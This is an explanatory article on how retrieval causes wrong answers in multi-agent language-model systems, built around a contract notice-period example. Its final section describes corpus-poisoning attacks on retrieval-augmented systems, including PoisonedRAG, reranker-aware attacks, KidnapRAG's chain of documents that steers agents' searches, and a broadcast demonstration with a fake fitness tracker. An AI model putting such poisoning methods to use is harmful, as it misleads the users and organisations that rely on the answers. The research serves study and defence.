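# Retrieval as a Point of Failure in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems

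## How a team of agents uses retrieved documents

A large language model's knowledge is limited to the text it was trained on. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds to that knowledge. Software first searches a collection of outside documents, called the corpus, and the model then uses the best passages to write its answer. Many developers also divide the work among a group of models, called an agent team, in which one model searches, another takes notes and another writes the final answer. An agent team can give a wrong answer even when every model in it works as intended. For example, if the search returns an outdated contract, the models may read and cite it correctly, but the answer will still be wrong.

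Developers accept this risk because retrieval can supply information that a model handles badly from memory. Sharma (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey of the field, lists up-to-date, domain-specific and verifiable information. To test how models handle outdated knowledge, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, questioned twelve models about medical recommendations that official bodies had reversed. All twelve did nearly perfectly on old reversals, but on recent ones accuracy fell to 0.76 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.5, though the recent questions may also have been harder. Models also cannot recall private information they never saw, such as a company's contracts. When an answer cites a clause in a retrieved contract, a lawyer can open the contract and check it.

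### The notice-period example

In a hypothetical case, a company's document store holds a 2021 supply contract, and clause 14.2 lets either party terminate it on 30 days' written notice. In 2024 the parties signed a one-page amendment with the operative line "For '30' in clause 14.2 read '60'." A manager asks the company's agent team for the notice period. The right answer is 60 days, but the index, the searchable data structure built from the store, still ranks the old contract first. The team replies "30 days" and accurately cites clause 14.2.

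### From the document to the prompt

Before anyone asks a question, indexing software converts each file into plain text and, if its builders follow the advice in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), keeps headings, timestamps and authorship as metadata. It then cuts the text into chunks, the units that the system indexes and retrieves. Chunk length is counted in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, and *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) gives 100 to 1,000 tokens as the typical range. The supply contract might yield forty chunks, while the amendment fits into one.

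An embedding model now turns every chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses 384 numbers per chunk. The embedding model processes each chunk on its own, so the vector for clause 14.2 does not reflect the later document that changed the clause.

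When the question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector **q**, and the retriever looks for the chunk vectors **e** that lie closest. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{e})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{e}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{e}\|}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the vectors had two numbers instead of 384, with the question at (4, 3), clause 14.2 at (3, 4) and the amendment at (0, 5), the clause would score 24/25 = 0.96 and the amendment 15/25 = 0.60. The clause scores higher because it is about termination and notice, as the question is, while the amendment mentions neither. The formula does not take dates or legal force into account.

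The same pattern appears in real corpora. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a search for whether a security flaw in the software library lodash is still unpatched. In a corpus of 2,300 documents, the search returns the original warning, while the release note for the fix ranks 420th because it is worded in terms of a "release" and a version number. Redrafting the amendment as a complete new contract would help only a little. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) uses the same change, from 30 to 60 days, and argues that a question is then almost equally similar to both versions. Xu does not measure this, but *VersionRAG* (2025) documents such a mix-up between releases of the programming platform Node.js and lists legal documents among the material at risk.

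Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the retriever's results. A common type, the cross-encoder, takes the question and a document together and outputs only a score, as *Generative AI-Based Virtual Assistant using Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains. Processing them together is more accurate than comparing two precomputed vectors but takes more compute, so the reranker works only on a shortlist from the retriever and cannot recover a chunk that the retriever left out.

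After reranking, the system keeps the k highest-ranked chunks, called the top-k, and discards the rest. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sets k at five in its main experiments. In the notice-period case, suppose the retriever returns twenty candidates, with clause 14.2 in first place and the amendment in ninth. If the reranker lifts the amendment to seventh and k is five, the system still discards it.

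Ordinary code pastes the surviving chunks into a prompt. The standard template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contains instructions to answer only from the provided context, to say so if the context is insufficient, and to cite sources by number. Each chunk is labeled with its source and page, but the template has no field for a date or for a newer document that replaces the source.

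Sharma writes the whole process as one formula, in which x is the question, y the answer and d₁ to dₖ the retrieved documents:

$$P(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{k}P(y\mid x,d_i)\,P(d_i\mid x)$$

The factor P(dᵢ | x) is the search component's estimate of how relevant a document is, and P(y | x, dᵢ) is the language model's probability of an answer given that document. This is an idealisation, since the systems above join all the chunks into one prompt and do not weigh them separately. But it shows why a better language model would not fix the problem here. The sum does not include the amendment, so improving how the model reads its documents cannot give the amendment any weight.

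### From one model to a team

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop." The model calls a search tool, reads the result, decides what to do next and perhaps searches again. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) breaks an agent down into reasoning, memory, planning and tool use. In an agent team, several agents have separate inputs or roles and exchange messages to complete one task.

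*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source systems that search the web and write long cited reports, and finds much the same roles in all of them. A searcher compresses search results into summaries and excerpts, a researcher turns these into notes with citations, and an orchestrator directs the work and assembles the final report. Other developers use different names for the roles. The system in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) has readers and an aggregator under its orchestrator, and Anthropic's has a lead agent, subagents and a separate agent that inserts the citations.

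Unlike the other roles, the searcher need not be an agent in the strict sense. In Nvidia's AI-Q, it is a call to a commercial search service that returns page excerpts and a machine-written answer. In MS-Agent, a small model summarises each page in response to a single prompt, but pages under 2,000 characters pass through verbatim.

Agents also differ in how much of the documents they can read. The orchestrator of TrajectoryKit, the third system that Hirsch and colleagues studied, never runs a search. It works from reports by its researcher agents and from summaries of pages whose addresses it already has. *IdeaScientist* (2026), a system for drafting research proposals, lets only one agent read full papers and gives the others bibliographic data and digests. So the agent that writes the answer often has the least direct access to the sources. It depends on text passed from one agent to the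 next, and citations can also get lost in these handoffs.

Broad questions justify the added complexity of a team of agents. On Anthropic's internal evaluation, a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, though multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, using 2025 models. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that simple fact-finding needs one agent, so a team would normally look up a notice period as one item in a larger job, such as reviewing every supply contract that a company could leave this year. The table follows that item through the components.

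| Step | What happens to the notice-period question | Does a language model write text here? |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Software cuts the contract into forty chunks and keeps the amendment as one | No |
| Embedding | A model converts each chunk, and later the query, into a vector | No, the model outputs only numbers |
| Planning | The orchestrator gives the question to a researcher | Yes |
| Query | The researcher writes "termination notice period supply contract" | Yes |
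| Retrieval | Similarity scores put clause 14.2 first and the amendment ninth | No |
| Reranking | A second model moves the amendment up to seventh | No, the usual type outputs only a score |
| Top-k cut | Software keeps five chunks and drops the amendment | No |
| Prompt assembly | Software pastes the five chunks into a template | No |
| Searcher | It condenses the chunks to "clause 14.2: 30 days' written notice" | Usually |
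| Researcher | It notes "The notice period is 30 days" and cites the clause | Yes |
| Orchestrator | It copies the figure and the citation into the answer | Yes |

The amendment is lost between retrieval and the cut, where no language model is writing anything. Unlike a fixed pipeline, an agent can search again. A researcher agent that searched for "amendments to the supply contract" would probably find the right page. But the five chunks in its prompt look complete, and nothing in them indicates that it should search again.

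### Three ways to arrive at a wrong number

"The notice period is 30 days" is false, and so would be "90 days" or "45 days". The user sees the same kind of mistake in each case, but the mistakes can have different causes that need different repairs.

Misinformation is false content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Suppose the store also contains a memo in which an employee, by mistake or on purpose, gave the notice period as 90 days. The memo was wrong on the day it was written. If the team retrieves it and answers "90 days", the index and the models have worked correctly, so someone has to correct or remove the memo.

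A data integrity failure leaves stored or transmitted information outdated, incomplete, altered or separated from its source. The 30-day answer is an example, because clause 14.2 is genuine and was correct for three years, but the system still presents it as the rule in force. Other accidents of this kind include a scanner missing the amendment's only page, a conversion error turning 60 into 50, and a researcher's note reaching the orchestrator without the date of the contract it came from. *ContextNest* (2026) points out that an index covering everything in storage can also return archived versions of a file beside the current one. The old contract should stay in storage because the company still needs its other clauses, but the system needs a record that the amendment overrides clause 14.2.

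The third fault is hallucination, in which the model invents content. Even when nothing is wrong with the documents, the researcher may write "45 days" when no passage in its prompt contains that figure. Hirsch and colleagues count a sentence as a hallucination if the agent's own inputs do not fully support it. Under this definition, if the orchestrator copies the invented 45 days from the researcher's note, only the researcher has hallucinated, and the orchestrator has inherited the error.

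These categories can overlap. Once the team tells the manager "30 days", that sentence is itself misinformation, and if someone files it in the store, the next search may find it. The label depends on which step one looks at, so it helps to ask where the information first went wrong.

### Why a faithful model can still be wrong

The 30-day answer passes Hirsch and colleagues' test at every stage. The researcher's note matches the chunk, the orchestrator's sentence matches the note, and the citation leads to a real clause that matches the answer. Faithfulness concerns only whether an output matches its inputs, so the test does not check whether those inputs are still correct.

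Ahmed and colleagues measured how often a model that answered correctly by itself became wrong after reading a genuine but outdated document. They used 317 cases, 100 of them from law, in which an official source had replaced an earlier answer. With no instruction to trust the document, this happened in 30% of cases for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model. An instruction to follow the document over prior knowledge raised the rates to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, was no safer and abandoned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right unaided. Four open models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100% of trials, so the willingness to follow documents that makes retrieval useful also lets outdated ones do harm. Because the experimenters placed each document directly in the prompt, these rates don't measure how often a search would return an outdated one.

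The problem is probably worse for a private contract than these rates suggest. The models in the experiment already knew the current answer and could weigh it against the old text. No model has memorized the amendment, so when the prompt contains only clause 14.2, "30 days" is the best-supported answer available.

A date on the document would not reliably help. Ahmed and colleagues kept 50 old documents unchanged and varied only the date on which the models had to answer, and the models' answers barely changed. When the prompt stated when the old rule stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in at least 47. But those models only had to choose between two printed options, one of which was correct. A team that learned only that clause 14.2 had lapsed in 2024 could warn the manager against relying on 30 days, but it would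 still have to find the amendment to answer 60 days.

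## Ordinary faults in indexing, search and ranking

In the notice-period example, the amendment was lost because it ranked seventh and the system kept only the top five chunks. A failed scan, an outdated index or a badly worded query could also have excluded it earlier. None of these faults requires anyone to plant a false document, and most produce no error message.

### The seven failure points of 2024

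*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) is an early catalogue of such faults by software engineers at Deakin University in Australia. It draws on three of their own systems. Cognitive Reviewer lets PhD students ask questions about research papers they upload. AI Tutor answers questions about a university course from its web pages, PDFs and transcribed videos, and went into a pilot with 200 students in late 2023. The third system answered 1,000 biomedical questions from the BioASQ dataset. The paper gives that system's document count as 4,017 in one place and 15,000 in another.

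Three of the seven failure points arise before the language model writes its answer. The corpus may not contain the answer, the right document may rank too low to be returned, or the system may drop it when trimming the results to fit the prompt. The other four occur during generation. The model may miss an answer that is in its prompt, use the wrong format, answer at the wrong level of detail or give only part of the answer. Vague questions can also cause the wrong level of detail.

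The lost amendment is an example of a document that ranked below the cutoff. Barnett and colleagues' list does not include outdated or duplicate documents, and they did not report how often each failure occurred. They concluded that developers can validate such a system only once it is in operation. Cognitive Reviewer, for example, indexes whatever a student uploads, so its developers cannot check the files in advance.

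### From the file to the index

The table shows how nine ordinary faults could affect the notice-period question. Each row assumes that everything else works.

| Fault | What enters | What leaves | Does anything signal an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing document | A store without the amendment | An index without it | Only if a download failed, and then in a log |
| Bad parsing | A scan of the amendment | Blank text, or "50" for "60" | Possibly for a blank page, not for a wrong digit |
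| Bad chunking | A page naming the contract, then the new wording | The wording without the contract's name | No |
| Outdated index | A corrected file | The old text and its old vector | No |
| Duplicate versions | Three copies of the 2021 contract | Clause 14.2 in three of the five places | No |
| Wrong access filter | A search restricted to the purchasing folder | Results without the amendment, which is in the legal folder | No |
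| Poorly worded query | "Supply contract notice" | Chunks about delivery notices | No |
| Ranking error | Twenty candidates, including the amendment | The amendment in seventh place | No |
| Top-k cut | Twenty ranked candidates | Five chunks | No |

Some documents are missing from an index because the indexing software could not fetch them. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to archive 87 official medical pages automatically, 48 of them blocked the software or were unavailable. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-Plus*, a test of 830 very hard questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. They dropped 137 of 1,142 candidate questions because each had at least one supporting page that they could not scrape. In some cases, the model that had collected the page addresses had invented them.

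Errors in parsing, the conversion to plain text, are hard to spot because wrong text looks like any other text. AI Tutor, for example, relies on a speech-recognition model to transcribe lectures. If the model transcribed a term incorrectly, the wrong term would enter the index as though the lecturer had said it.

Chunking can separate a sentence from the words that give it meaning. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", so the retriever scored it too low. Chunking can also delete text. The pipeline in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* discards fragments of 20 tokens or fewer. With 80-token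 chunks, 23 of 500 questions lost their answer before any search, but with 140-token chunks only three did.

An index is a copy, so it keeps the old text of an edited file until the file is indexed again. The *RAG Failure Mode Checklist*, a troubleshooting guide from the retrieval-software maker LlamaIndex, also describes systems that go live with an empty or half-built index. In other cases, developers change the embedding model but keep the old vectors. If the new vectors have the same length as the old ones, the similarity formula still returns a ranking, but the scores no longer mean much. LlamaIndex recommends running a query with a known answer after every deployment, which would catch an empty index at once.

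Refreshing the index does not help when the store holds several versions of a document. In *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for outdated information, retrievers returned outdated documents at hit rates above 50%. Retrievers that ignored time found outdated text slightly more often than current text. Ahmed and colleagues tried reranking by date as well as relevance on sets of one current and two outdated documents. Outdated text then overturned a smaller share of correct answers, with a drop of 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The gain was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could favor the outdated text. Reranking by date would probably move the 2024 amendment up, but it would also push down the clauses of the 2021 contract that are still in force.

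Access filters restrict a search to certain dates, departments or permissions. Without a filter, the system may use last year's report to answer a question about this year, and LlamaIndex notes that users then complain that the system "knows too much". A filter that is too strict hides needed documents. Warning the manager that the search had left something out would help, but it could also reveal that a confidential file exists, which is a reason not to give the warning.

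### From the query to the top-k

Small differences in the wording of a query can change the results. Leung and colleagues describe a question about the financing of two companies, Vanguard Media Group and Energex, for which all the top-ranked chunks concerned only one company. An obvious fix would be to search for each company separately. A query may also depend on an earlier conversation. AI Tutor rewrites requests such as "Explain this concept further" before searching, because the retriever cannot identify the concept from the request alone.

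Two measures describe how well a ranking survives the top-k cut. Recall at k is the share of all relevant chunks that appear among the first k results, and precision at k is the share of those k results that are relevant:

$$\text{Recall@}k=\frac{\text{relevant chunks in the top }k}{\text{all relevant chunks}}\qquad \text{Precision@}k=\frac{\text{relevant chunks in the top }k}{k}$$

Suppose that a full answer to the manager needs three chunks: clause 14.2, a clause defining "days" as calendar days, and the amendment. After reranking, the list might look like this:

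| Rank (k) | Chunk | Relevant? | Recall at k | Precision at k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clause 14.2 | Yes | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | Effects of termination | No | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 3 | Definition of "days" | Yes | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | Another supplier's notice clause | No | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 5 | Template for a termination letter | No | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
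| 6 | Notice of price changes | No | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 7 | The amendment | Yes | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/7 = 0.43 |

With k at five, recall is 0.67 and precision is 0.40. The recall figure understates the failure because the formula gives all relevant chunks equal weight, and the missing chunk is the one that changes the answer. Calculating either number also requires someone to mark the relevant chunks first. Developers can do that for a set of test questions, but not for each new question a manager types in.

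On hard questions, recall can be very low. Chen and colleagues compared five retrievers, using each full question as a single query. The best one placed 14.5% of the evidence documents in the top five, 47.7% in the top 100 and 76.7% in the top 1,000. BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, placed only 1.2% in the top five. But agents don't have to use the full question as a single query. On the same benchmark, *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) found that a well-configured BM25 can give an agent a high-recall set of candidates if the search goes deep enough into the ranking.

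A larger k would retrieve the amendment, but it also lengthens the prompt. In *A Systems-Level Analysis*, the retriever found the right source for a 0.726 share of questions at k = 2 and 0.834 at k = 5. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 0.455 at k = 2 to 0.481 at k = 3, then fell to 0.367 at k = 5. That study used a small, old model that could read only 512 tokens, so some of the decline may come from truncated prompts. Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Fundamental Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, tested somewhat larger models and found that five to ten documents worked best for question answering, with little change beyond ten.

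A search tool may return the right document but leave out the part that contains the answer. Chen and colleagues showed agents only the first 512 tokens of each result to save money. For 13.5% of the questions, none of the documents containing the answer had it in those first 512 tokens. Giving GPT-4.1 a tool for opening whole documents raised its accuracy from 35.42% to 43.61%.

### Why the faults stay silent

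Some chunks are always closest to the query, so a similarity search can return five results even when nothing in the store is relevant. An exact-match search can return no results, so the agent can tell that nothing matched. The agents in *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) search with exact conditions, and a fallback for queries with no matches handled 36.8 to 53.7% of their search calls. The fallback returned ranked results whose terms the agent could use to loosen its query. Developers can set a minimum score for similarity search, but clause 14.2 scored 0.96 and would pass any sensible threshold.

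The language model is the next component that might detect a gap. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the retrieved text was insufficient. A strict prompt can make a model abstain. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) told a model to answer only from the context and gave it true but off-topic passages. The model abstained in all 147 runs, even when it could have answered from memory.

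Instructions to abstain work less well when the retrieved text looks like an answer. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), an earlier test on small models found that these instructions worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) created misleading evidence by replacing the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. Clause 14.2 without its amendment misleads in much the same way, so telling the team to abstain would probably not stop it from answering "30 days".

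People also have trouble locating the fault. In *RAGTrace*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 researchers and professionals who use language models. When an answer was wrong, the interviewees struggled to tell whether the search had missed the information or the model had misread it.

### How often retrieval causes the wrong answer

Leung and colleagues ran a pipeline with chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation on 3,108 questions about finance, law and medicine, and got 832 wrong answers. An automatic classifier attributed 239 of them to chunking, 262 to retrieval, 59 to reranking and 272 to generation, which puts the origin of two thirds of the errors before generation. When the researchers labeled 377 errors by hand, that share was three quarters. The classifier's labels matched theirs on the stage in only 57.8% of cases, so its exact split is not very reliable. Both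 counts exclude faults in the corpus itself, such as a missing document.

They then split the text at sentence boundaries and passed more chunks to the model. Total errors fell from 832 to 534, but generation errors rose from 272 to 288, making up more than half of the total. The share of errors due to retrieval therefore depends heavily on how well developers have built the rest of the pipeline.

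When Chen and colleagues removed the search and put all the evidence documents directly into GPT-4.1's prompt, the model answered 93.49% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.42% when it searched with the best retriever and 14.58% with BM25. Reading was clearly not the main difficulty, though the comparison slightly exaggerates the role of search, because supplying the evidence directly also removed the distracting documents and the 512-token limit.

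*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) tested six newer agents on the same benchmark. For five of them, 51.6 to 64.1% of failed runs never retrieved a document containing the answer. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, the figure was 48.0%, or 24.4% excluding runs that ended without an answer.

In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute a smaller share of failures to missing evidence. They sorted 1,243 failed runs by eight models into six categories by cause. The largest category, poor handling of candidate answers, accounted for 27.2%, so gaps in search coverage must have accounted for less. However, they kept only runs in which an annotator could identify the decisive error from the log, which may have excluded cases where the evidence never appeared.

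The type of question matters at least as much. In *Explore Before Committing* (2026), agents never established a reliable search direction in about 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp, which asks for obscure facts, but in only around 6% on GAIA, where they more often failed when putting the answer together. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, retrieval failed on 42.7 to 46.5% of questions in a hard collection, while on collections drawn from Wikipedia the main problem was combining the evidence. In *FAIR-RAG* (2025), which searches repeatedly, retrieval caused 32.5% of 200 errors and generation caused 31.0%. The rest came from the system's decisions about how to split questions and filter results.

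So retrieval often causes half or more of the errors when the evidence is hard to find, and far fewer when it is easy to find. None of these studies tested a team searching a private store of contracts, where the proportions could differ.

### When each agent must find a different document

Dividing the search among agents adds another way to fail. Suppose one agent has to find the supply contract, another the amendment and a third the letter confirming that the contract is still running. If each succeeds 90% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that the team finds everything is

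$$0.9\times0.9\times0.9=0.729$$

or 72.9%. With ten necessary documents it would be about 35%. To reach 90% for three documents, each agent would have to succeed about 96.5% of the time.

Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because the agents usually share an index, an embedding model and often a language model. Let c be the chance that a shared fault, such as a half-built index, stops all three agents at once. To keep each agent's overall success rate at 0.9, its rate in the absence of that fault must be 0.9/(1 − c). The chance that all three succeed is then

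$$(1-c)\left(\frac{0.9}{1-c}\right)^3=\frac{0.729}{(1-c)^2}$$

This gives 72.9% when c is 0, about 80.8% when c is 0.05 and 90% when c is 0.1, at which point the agents always fail together. Correlation leaves the average number of missing documents unchanged, but makes a complete set more likely because the documents tend to go missing together. Failures can also exclude one another, for instance if only one agent at a time ever runs out of its search budget. If no two agents ever fail together, the chance of a complete set falls to 70%.

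The effect reverses when the agents serve as backups. If three agents all look for the amendment and fail independently, at least one finds it 99.9% of the time. With c at 0.05 this falls to about 95%, and with c at 0.1 the two extra agents add nothing. A shared index, like a shared faulty source, removes much of the protection that backup agents should provide. Separate runs of the same model also tend to start with similar queries. *Explore Before Committing* measured query overlap among five runs per BrowseComp question, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical queries). The average was 0.53 in the first round and 0.16 by the third, so backup agents may need several rounds before their searches differ much.

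The 90% in these examples is illustrative and may be too high for hard searches. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 with the best retriever found 79% of the evidence documents. If three independent searches each succeeded at that rate, all three would succeed 49% of the time.

### Searching again

An agent that misses a document can try another query, and this often works. When Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the small open model gpt-oss-20B from low to high, its average number of searches per question rose from about 2 to 24, and its accuracy rose from 13.37% to 34.58%. Longer reasoning probably accounts for part of that gain. A better retriever can improve accuracy without more searches. It raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.12% while slightly reducing the number of searches.

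Liu and Zhu found no such benefit from more searching when they compared different agents. The most accurate, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% of questions correctly with a median of 14 searches, while gpt-oss-120b used 33 and reached 38.0%. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of evidence an agent found, though across only six agents. Agents mostly found useful documents early, and in runs that ended in a wrong answer they often kept searching long after they had stopped finding new evidence. Liu and Zhu estimate that a limit of 20 searches would preserve 86 to 92% of each agent's accuracy, assuming that stopping early would not change the answers.

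Every search also adds text to the agent's prompt. One agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, ended 38% of its runs without an answer, mostly because it had run out of space in its context window. Some of those runs had already retrieved a document containing the answer.

Further searches can also go in the wrong direction. *When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) describes how an irrelevant first result can lead an agent to base its next query on a false premise, although a later search may still correct the error. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that agents mostly search from their own guesses rather than from leads in the documents, and often fail to use supporting evidence when they find it. An agent that already believes the notice period is 30 days may therefore use its extra searches to confirm clause 14.2.

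Liu and Zhu suggest that agents stop searching when they have enough evidence, not after a fixed number of searches. For the supply contract, someone would have to define "enough" in advance. A company could require a search for amendments to every contract under review, even when the first search returns a clause that seems to answer the question.

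## Deliberately false documents and the filters against them

Faults in indexing and ranking are accidental, but someone can also deliberately add a false document to a corpus so that a search returns it and the answer changes. Security researchers call this corpus poisoning. In the notice-period example, a supplier who wants more warning before losing a customer could get a memo into the company's store that gives the period as 90 days. The supplier could do this without access to the models, the search software or the manager's question. Adding a document that the system indexes would be enough, and anyone can do that on the open web.

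### The two conditions

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, name two conditions that an attack must meet. Under the retrieval condition, the search has to return the false document. Under the generation condition, the document then has to change the model's answer. The chance of success is the product of the two:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{answer changes}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

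If the 90-day memo reached the top five in 80% of searches and changed the answer in half of those, the attack would work 40% of the time. A defence can lower either how often the memo reaches the top five or how often it then changes the answer.

Published attack success rates are hard to compare because researchers define success differently. Pathmanathan and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the search returns at least one false document, whatever the model then answers. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, count only answers that match the one the attacker wanted.

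A false document does not always meet the generation condition, even when it is in the prompt. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested this by skipping the search and placing poisoned documents directly in the prompts of five models, alongside five genuine documents. The poisoned documents gave dangerous advice about computer security. GPT-5.3 repeated the advice in 7 of 15 scenarios, and Llama 4 did so in 14. The sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the choice of model matters.

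### PoisonedRAG and the pipelines that followed

Most later studies use PoisonedRAG, an attack Zou and colleagues presented in 2024, for comparison. Thornton reports its main result as 90% success on standard question-answering benchmarks. But Nie and colleagues point out that such experiments commonly index whole documents and send the retriever's results straight to the model, while commercial systems typically split documents into chunks and rerank the results.

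To see what difference this makes, they ran PoisonedRAG, two newer attacks called The RAG Paradox and Joint-GCG, and an attack of their own against six language models on three sets of questions. The table gives the share of questions that received the attacker's answer, as a range across all models and question sets.

| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
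| The RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| Nie and colleagues' attack | 90–96% | 89–96% |

Chunking explains part of the drop. A false document may resemble the question as a whole, while none of its pieces does. Nie and colleagues measured this by dividing the similarity of the best chunk c by that of the whole document D:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{\max_{c}\,\mathrm{sim}(q,c)}{\mathrm{sim}(q,D)}$$

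With chunks of 128 characters, PoisonedRAG's documents had a median retention of 0.32, but rerankers reliably promoted a chunk only when its retention was about 0.70 or higher. Rerankers are a further obstacle to these documents because they score coherent passages that contain an answer higher than other passages.

However, the chunks in this experiment were unusually short. Even the largest were 512 characters, or about 130 tokens, which is near the bottom of the typical range. In a system with larger chunks, a short false document might stay in one piece, and PoisonedRAG might then do better than 12 to 17%.

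The extra stages in a full retrieval pipeline also fail to stop an attacker who prepares for them. Nie and colleagues designed their own attack for someone who has open-source models of the same type as the target's retriever and reranker, but no access to the target's own models or chunk settings. It worked about as well against the full pipeline as against a retriever alone. Its success rate fell to about 15% when they prepared the documents for the retriever only, so most of its success came from preparing for the reranker too. Four existing defences reduced the full attack's success rate to 65–86%.

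Some of these successes may be less harmful than they sound. With GPT-4o on one question set and no reranker, 88.2% of responses under the PoisonedRAG attack matched the attacker's answer, yet 32.6% contained the correct answer. If both figures cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the responses contained both answers, and a careful reader would have noticed the conflict.

### How much of the question an attacker must know

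An attacker can rarely predict the exact words a user or agent will type. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters on 623 questions from two scientific search benchmarks, SciFact and NFCorpus. In the main test, the attacker knew the question and added five documents written for it, which made up 0.10 to 0.14% of the corpus. Ranking quality fell by 40.2 to 61.5% across three retrievers.

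Their measure, nDCG@10, gives more credit to relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. A relevant document at rank r contributes

$$\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

which is 1 at first place and 0.36 at sixth. So if a question has one relevant document and five false ones push it from first place to sixth, the score falls by 64%, although the document is still on the list. This is roughly what happened on SciFact. With a retriever that combined keyword and meaning-based search, the share of questions with genuine evidence in the top ten fell only from 66.3% to 54.7%. But in a system that keeps five chunks, the false documents could fill the whole prompt.

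With that retriever, a single false document was enough to reach the top ten for every SciFact question. On 162 longer questions, an attacker who knew only two randomly chosen words of the question got a false document into the top ten 39.5% of the time, and one who knew four words did so 89.5% of the time. Someone who knew that a manager would ask about notice in a supply contract would probably know enough to do this. Sung and colleagues measured only retrieval, so their results don't show how often the false documents would have changed the answer.

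### Agents that search in several steps

An agent can search again after reading a false document, which gives genuine evidence more chances to appear. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the PoisonedRAG attack on agents built from four open models, using three sets of questions, where each question requires several facts. The attack produced the attacker's answer in only 0 to 10% of cases.

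Even the attacks that mostly failed to produce the attacker's answer made the system less accurate. With Llama 3.3 70B on one question set, PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's answer 8% of the time, but the share of correct answers fell from 75% to 56%. That drop would partly serve an attacker who only wants to prevent correct answers.

Choi and colleagues designed KidnapRAG, an attack that uses a series of documents to draw the agent from one search to the next, away from the original question. It succeeded in 23 to 78% of cases. With the same Llama model and questions, only 20% of answers were still correct. The attacker must be able to see the agent's queries, which some commercial research agents display as they work, and to publish documents that the search tool will index. Hiding the queries would make the attack harder to prepare, but it would also make the search harder for honest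 users to check.

These rates probably exaggerate the difference between the two attacks. In the main tests, the attacker's goal was the same harmful response to every question, which is hard for PoisonedRAG to achieve because its documents directly support one answer. An agent might more readily accept a plausible but wrong notice period. Choi and colleagues also tested agents individually, so their figures don't show what happens after an agent reports a false finding to its team.

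### A fitness tracker that did not exist

On March 15, 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV demonstrated corpus poisoning on the public web in its annual program on consumer rights. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), an industry insider bought software on a Chinese shopping site at CCTV's request and used it to invent a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, with fake reviews and fake experts. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) lists "quantum-entanglement sensors" among the tracker's advertised features.

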